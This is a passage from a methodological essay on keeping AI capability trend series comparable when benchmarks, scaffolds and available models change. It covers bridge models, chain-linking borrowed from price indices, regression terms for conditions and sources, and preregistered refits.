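Testers often can't rerun the models they need. In January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer public, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR measured o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them, but only with the old software.

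This problem is easier to prevent than to repair. A tester could keep a small set of bridge models and run them under the new conditions before dropping the old conditions, or as soon as a developer announces that a model will be withdrawn. The set should include open-weight models, because the tester can store their weights and run them indefinitely. However, they are an imperfect substitute for closed models because they usually trail the leading ones by some months, and a new scaffold may help them by a different amount.

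If no suitable model is available, the tester should end the old series and start a new one, leaving a visible gap in the chart. An estimated adjustment can still be useful, but it should appear in a separate version of the chart that states the assumption.

### What price indices do about the same problem

Government statisticians who measure inflation also have to compare things that change over time. They track the price of a fixed basket of goods, but shops stop selling some products and start selling others. When the statisticians update the basket, they price both the old and the new one in the same month and use the overlap to join the two series. This is called *chain-linking*:

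linked index = new index × (old index / new index, both in the overlap month)

For example, suppose the old index stands at 120 in December, when the new one starts at 100. If the new index reaches 103 in March, the linked index is 103 × 120 / 100, or 123.6. The linked index shows the 3% rise in prices, and the change of basket doesn't cause a jump.

The same formula works for time horizons, with a bridge model's results replacing the overlap month. For benchmark scores, an analyst would normally link the series by adding a constant on the logit scale.

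Links between AI tests are much less precise, though. A national price index uses thousands of prices from the overlap month, so a few mistakes hardly matter. METR re-estimated only 14 models. Among the seven that its announcement compares directly, the ratio of new to old horizons ranges from 0.42 for one version of GPT-4 to 1.55 for GPT-5. An analyst who linked the two releases through a single model could more than halve the old horizons or raise them by about half, depending on the model. Using the average ratio would hide the opposite shifts in older and newer models.

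Errors also accumulate with each link. If a series has four links, each with an independent standard error of 4 points, the estimated gap between the first and last versions has a standard error of 8 points. Price statisticians have a related problem called *chain drift*, in which a frequently linked index fails to return to its starting value even though all prices have returned to theirs.

AI testers can run an open-weight model from 2023 on a test written in 2026, whereas price statisticians can't collect prices for a product from before it existed. Testers can therefore compare the oldest and newest versions of a benchmark directly, without relying on the links between them. If the direct comparison differs from the linked series by more than chance would explain, at least one link is wrong, or the effect of the version changes differs between models.

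### Fitting the trend

The safest fit uses scores from one version and one source. Analysts who need a longer series can combine several, but they should label each version in the chart and include the differences in the regression:

logit(score) = a + b·t + c[conditions] + s[source] + m[model] + error

Here b is the rate of progress. The terms c and s are separate constants for each set of conditions and each source, such as a developer or an independent tester. The term m allows a model to be better or worse than the trend predicts for its date. Without it, ten scores for one model would count as ten independent pieces of evidence about progress. If a change in conditions helps newer models more, the analyst can also let c vary with the release date. (For time horizons, the left side would be the logarithm of the horizon.)

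Regressions of this kind are already used for individual benchmarks. In a 2026 NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend explicit statistical models for benchmark results, partly because these models can show how much of the variation comes from each cause. Hardy and colleagues fit a similar model to agent leaderboards. A regression for a time series would also include the release date.

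The bridge runs should go into this regression as ordinary rows. The analyst then doesn't have to subtract a correction first, and the interval for the slope includes the uncertainty in the correction. In the six-model example, with a standard error of 4 points on each score, the standard error of the slope would be about 1.0 points a quarter if the scaffold had never changed. With the change and no reruns it is 2.0, and the two reruns reduce it to about 1.3. These figures assume true progress follows a straight line.

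When there are no bridge models, the estimate of the scaffold's effect depends mostly on that assumption, because the regression can only estimate the effect by attributing any departure from the line to it. This would be circular in a study of whether progress accelerated. Statistical techniques can't fully fix the problem. Hardy and colleagues point out that a Bayesian model will still produce estimates when parts of a dataset have no models or scaffolds in common, but the data don't determine the difference between those parts.

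Before fitting anything, an analyst should list which models connect each pair of versions or sources. If two changes always occur together, the regression can't separate their effects, so it should have one term for both. For instance, source and scaffold need a single term if every developer's score uses the developer's own scaffold and every independent run uses a plain one.

#### Refitting and reporting a range

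The analyst should then refit the trend separately for each version and source, which can expose a level shift that the pooled fit hides, as in the six-model example. A pooled slope well outside the range of the separate slopes suggests that the switch between versions is creating part of the trend, although without bridge models, a real jump in capability would look the same.

It also helps to refit the trend with one source or version left out at a time. If the slope changes a lot without a group of scores, readers should know that the result depends on those scores. For short series, the analyst should do the same with individual models, since one early model can have a large effect on the slope.

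The final report should give all of these slopes, each with its own confidence interval. Their average could be meaningless. For example, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, it would combine a 2-point rise in OpenAI's scores with a 29-point rise in Scale AI's. The range of slopes isn't a confidence interval, because all the fits could share the same error.

Analysts could still mislead readers by choosing which fits to include. To prevent this, they can publish the list of fits, the rule for selecting models and the test for acceleration before they see the next batch of scores. This is called *preregistration*, and the International Network calls it best practice for AI evaluations. It suits capability trends particularly well because new models come out every few weeks and soon provide data that analysts couldn't have seen when they chose the fits. If only some of the listed fits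 show an acceleration, analysts should report that the result depends on the measurement conditions and say which bridge runs would settle it.
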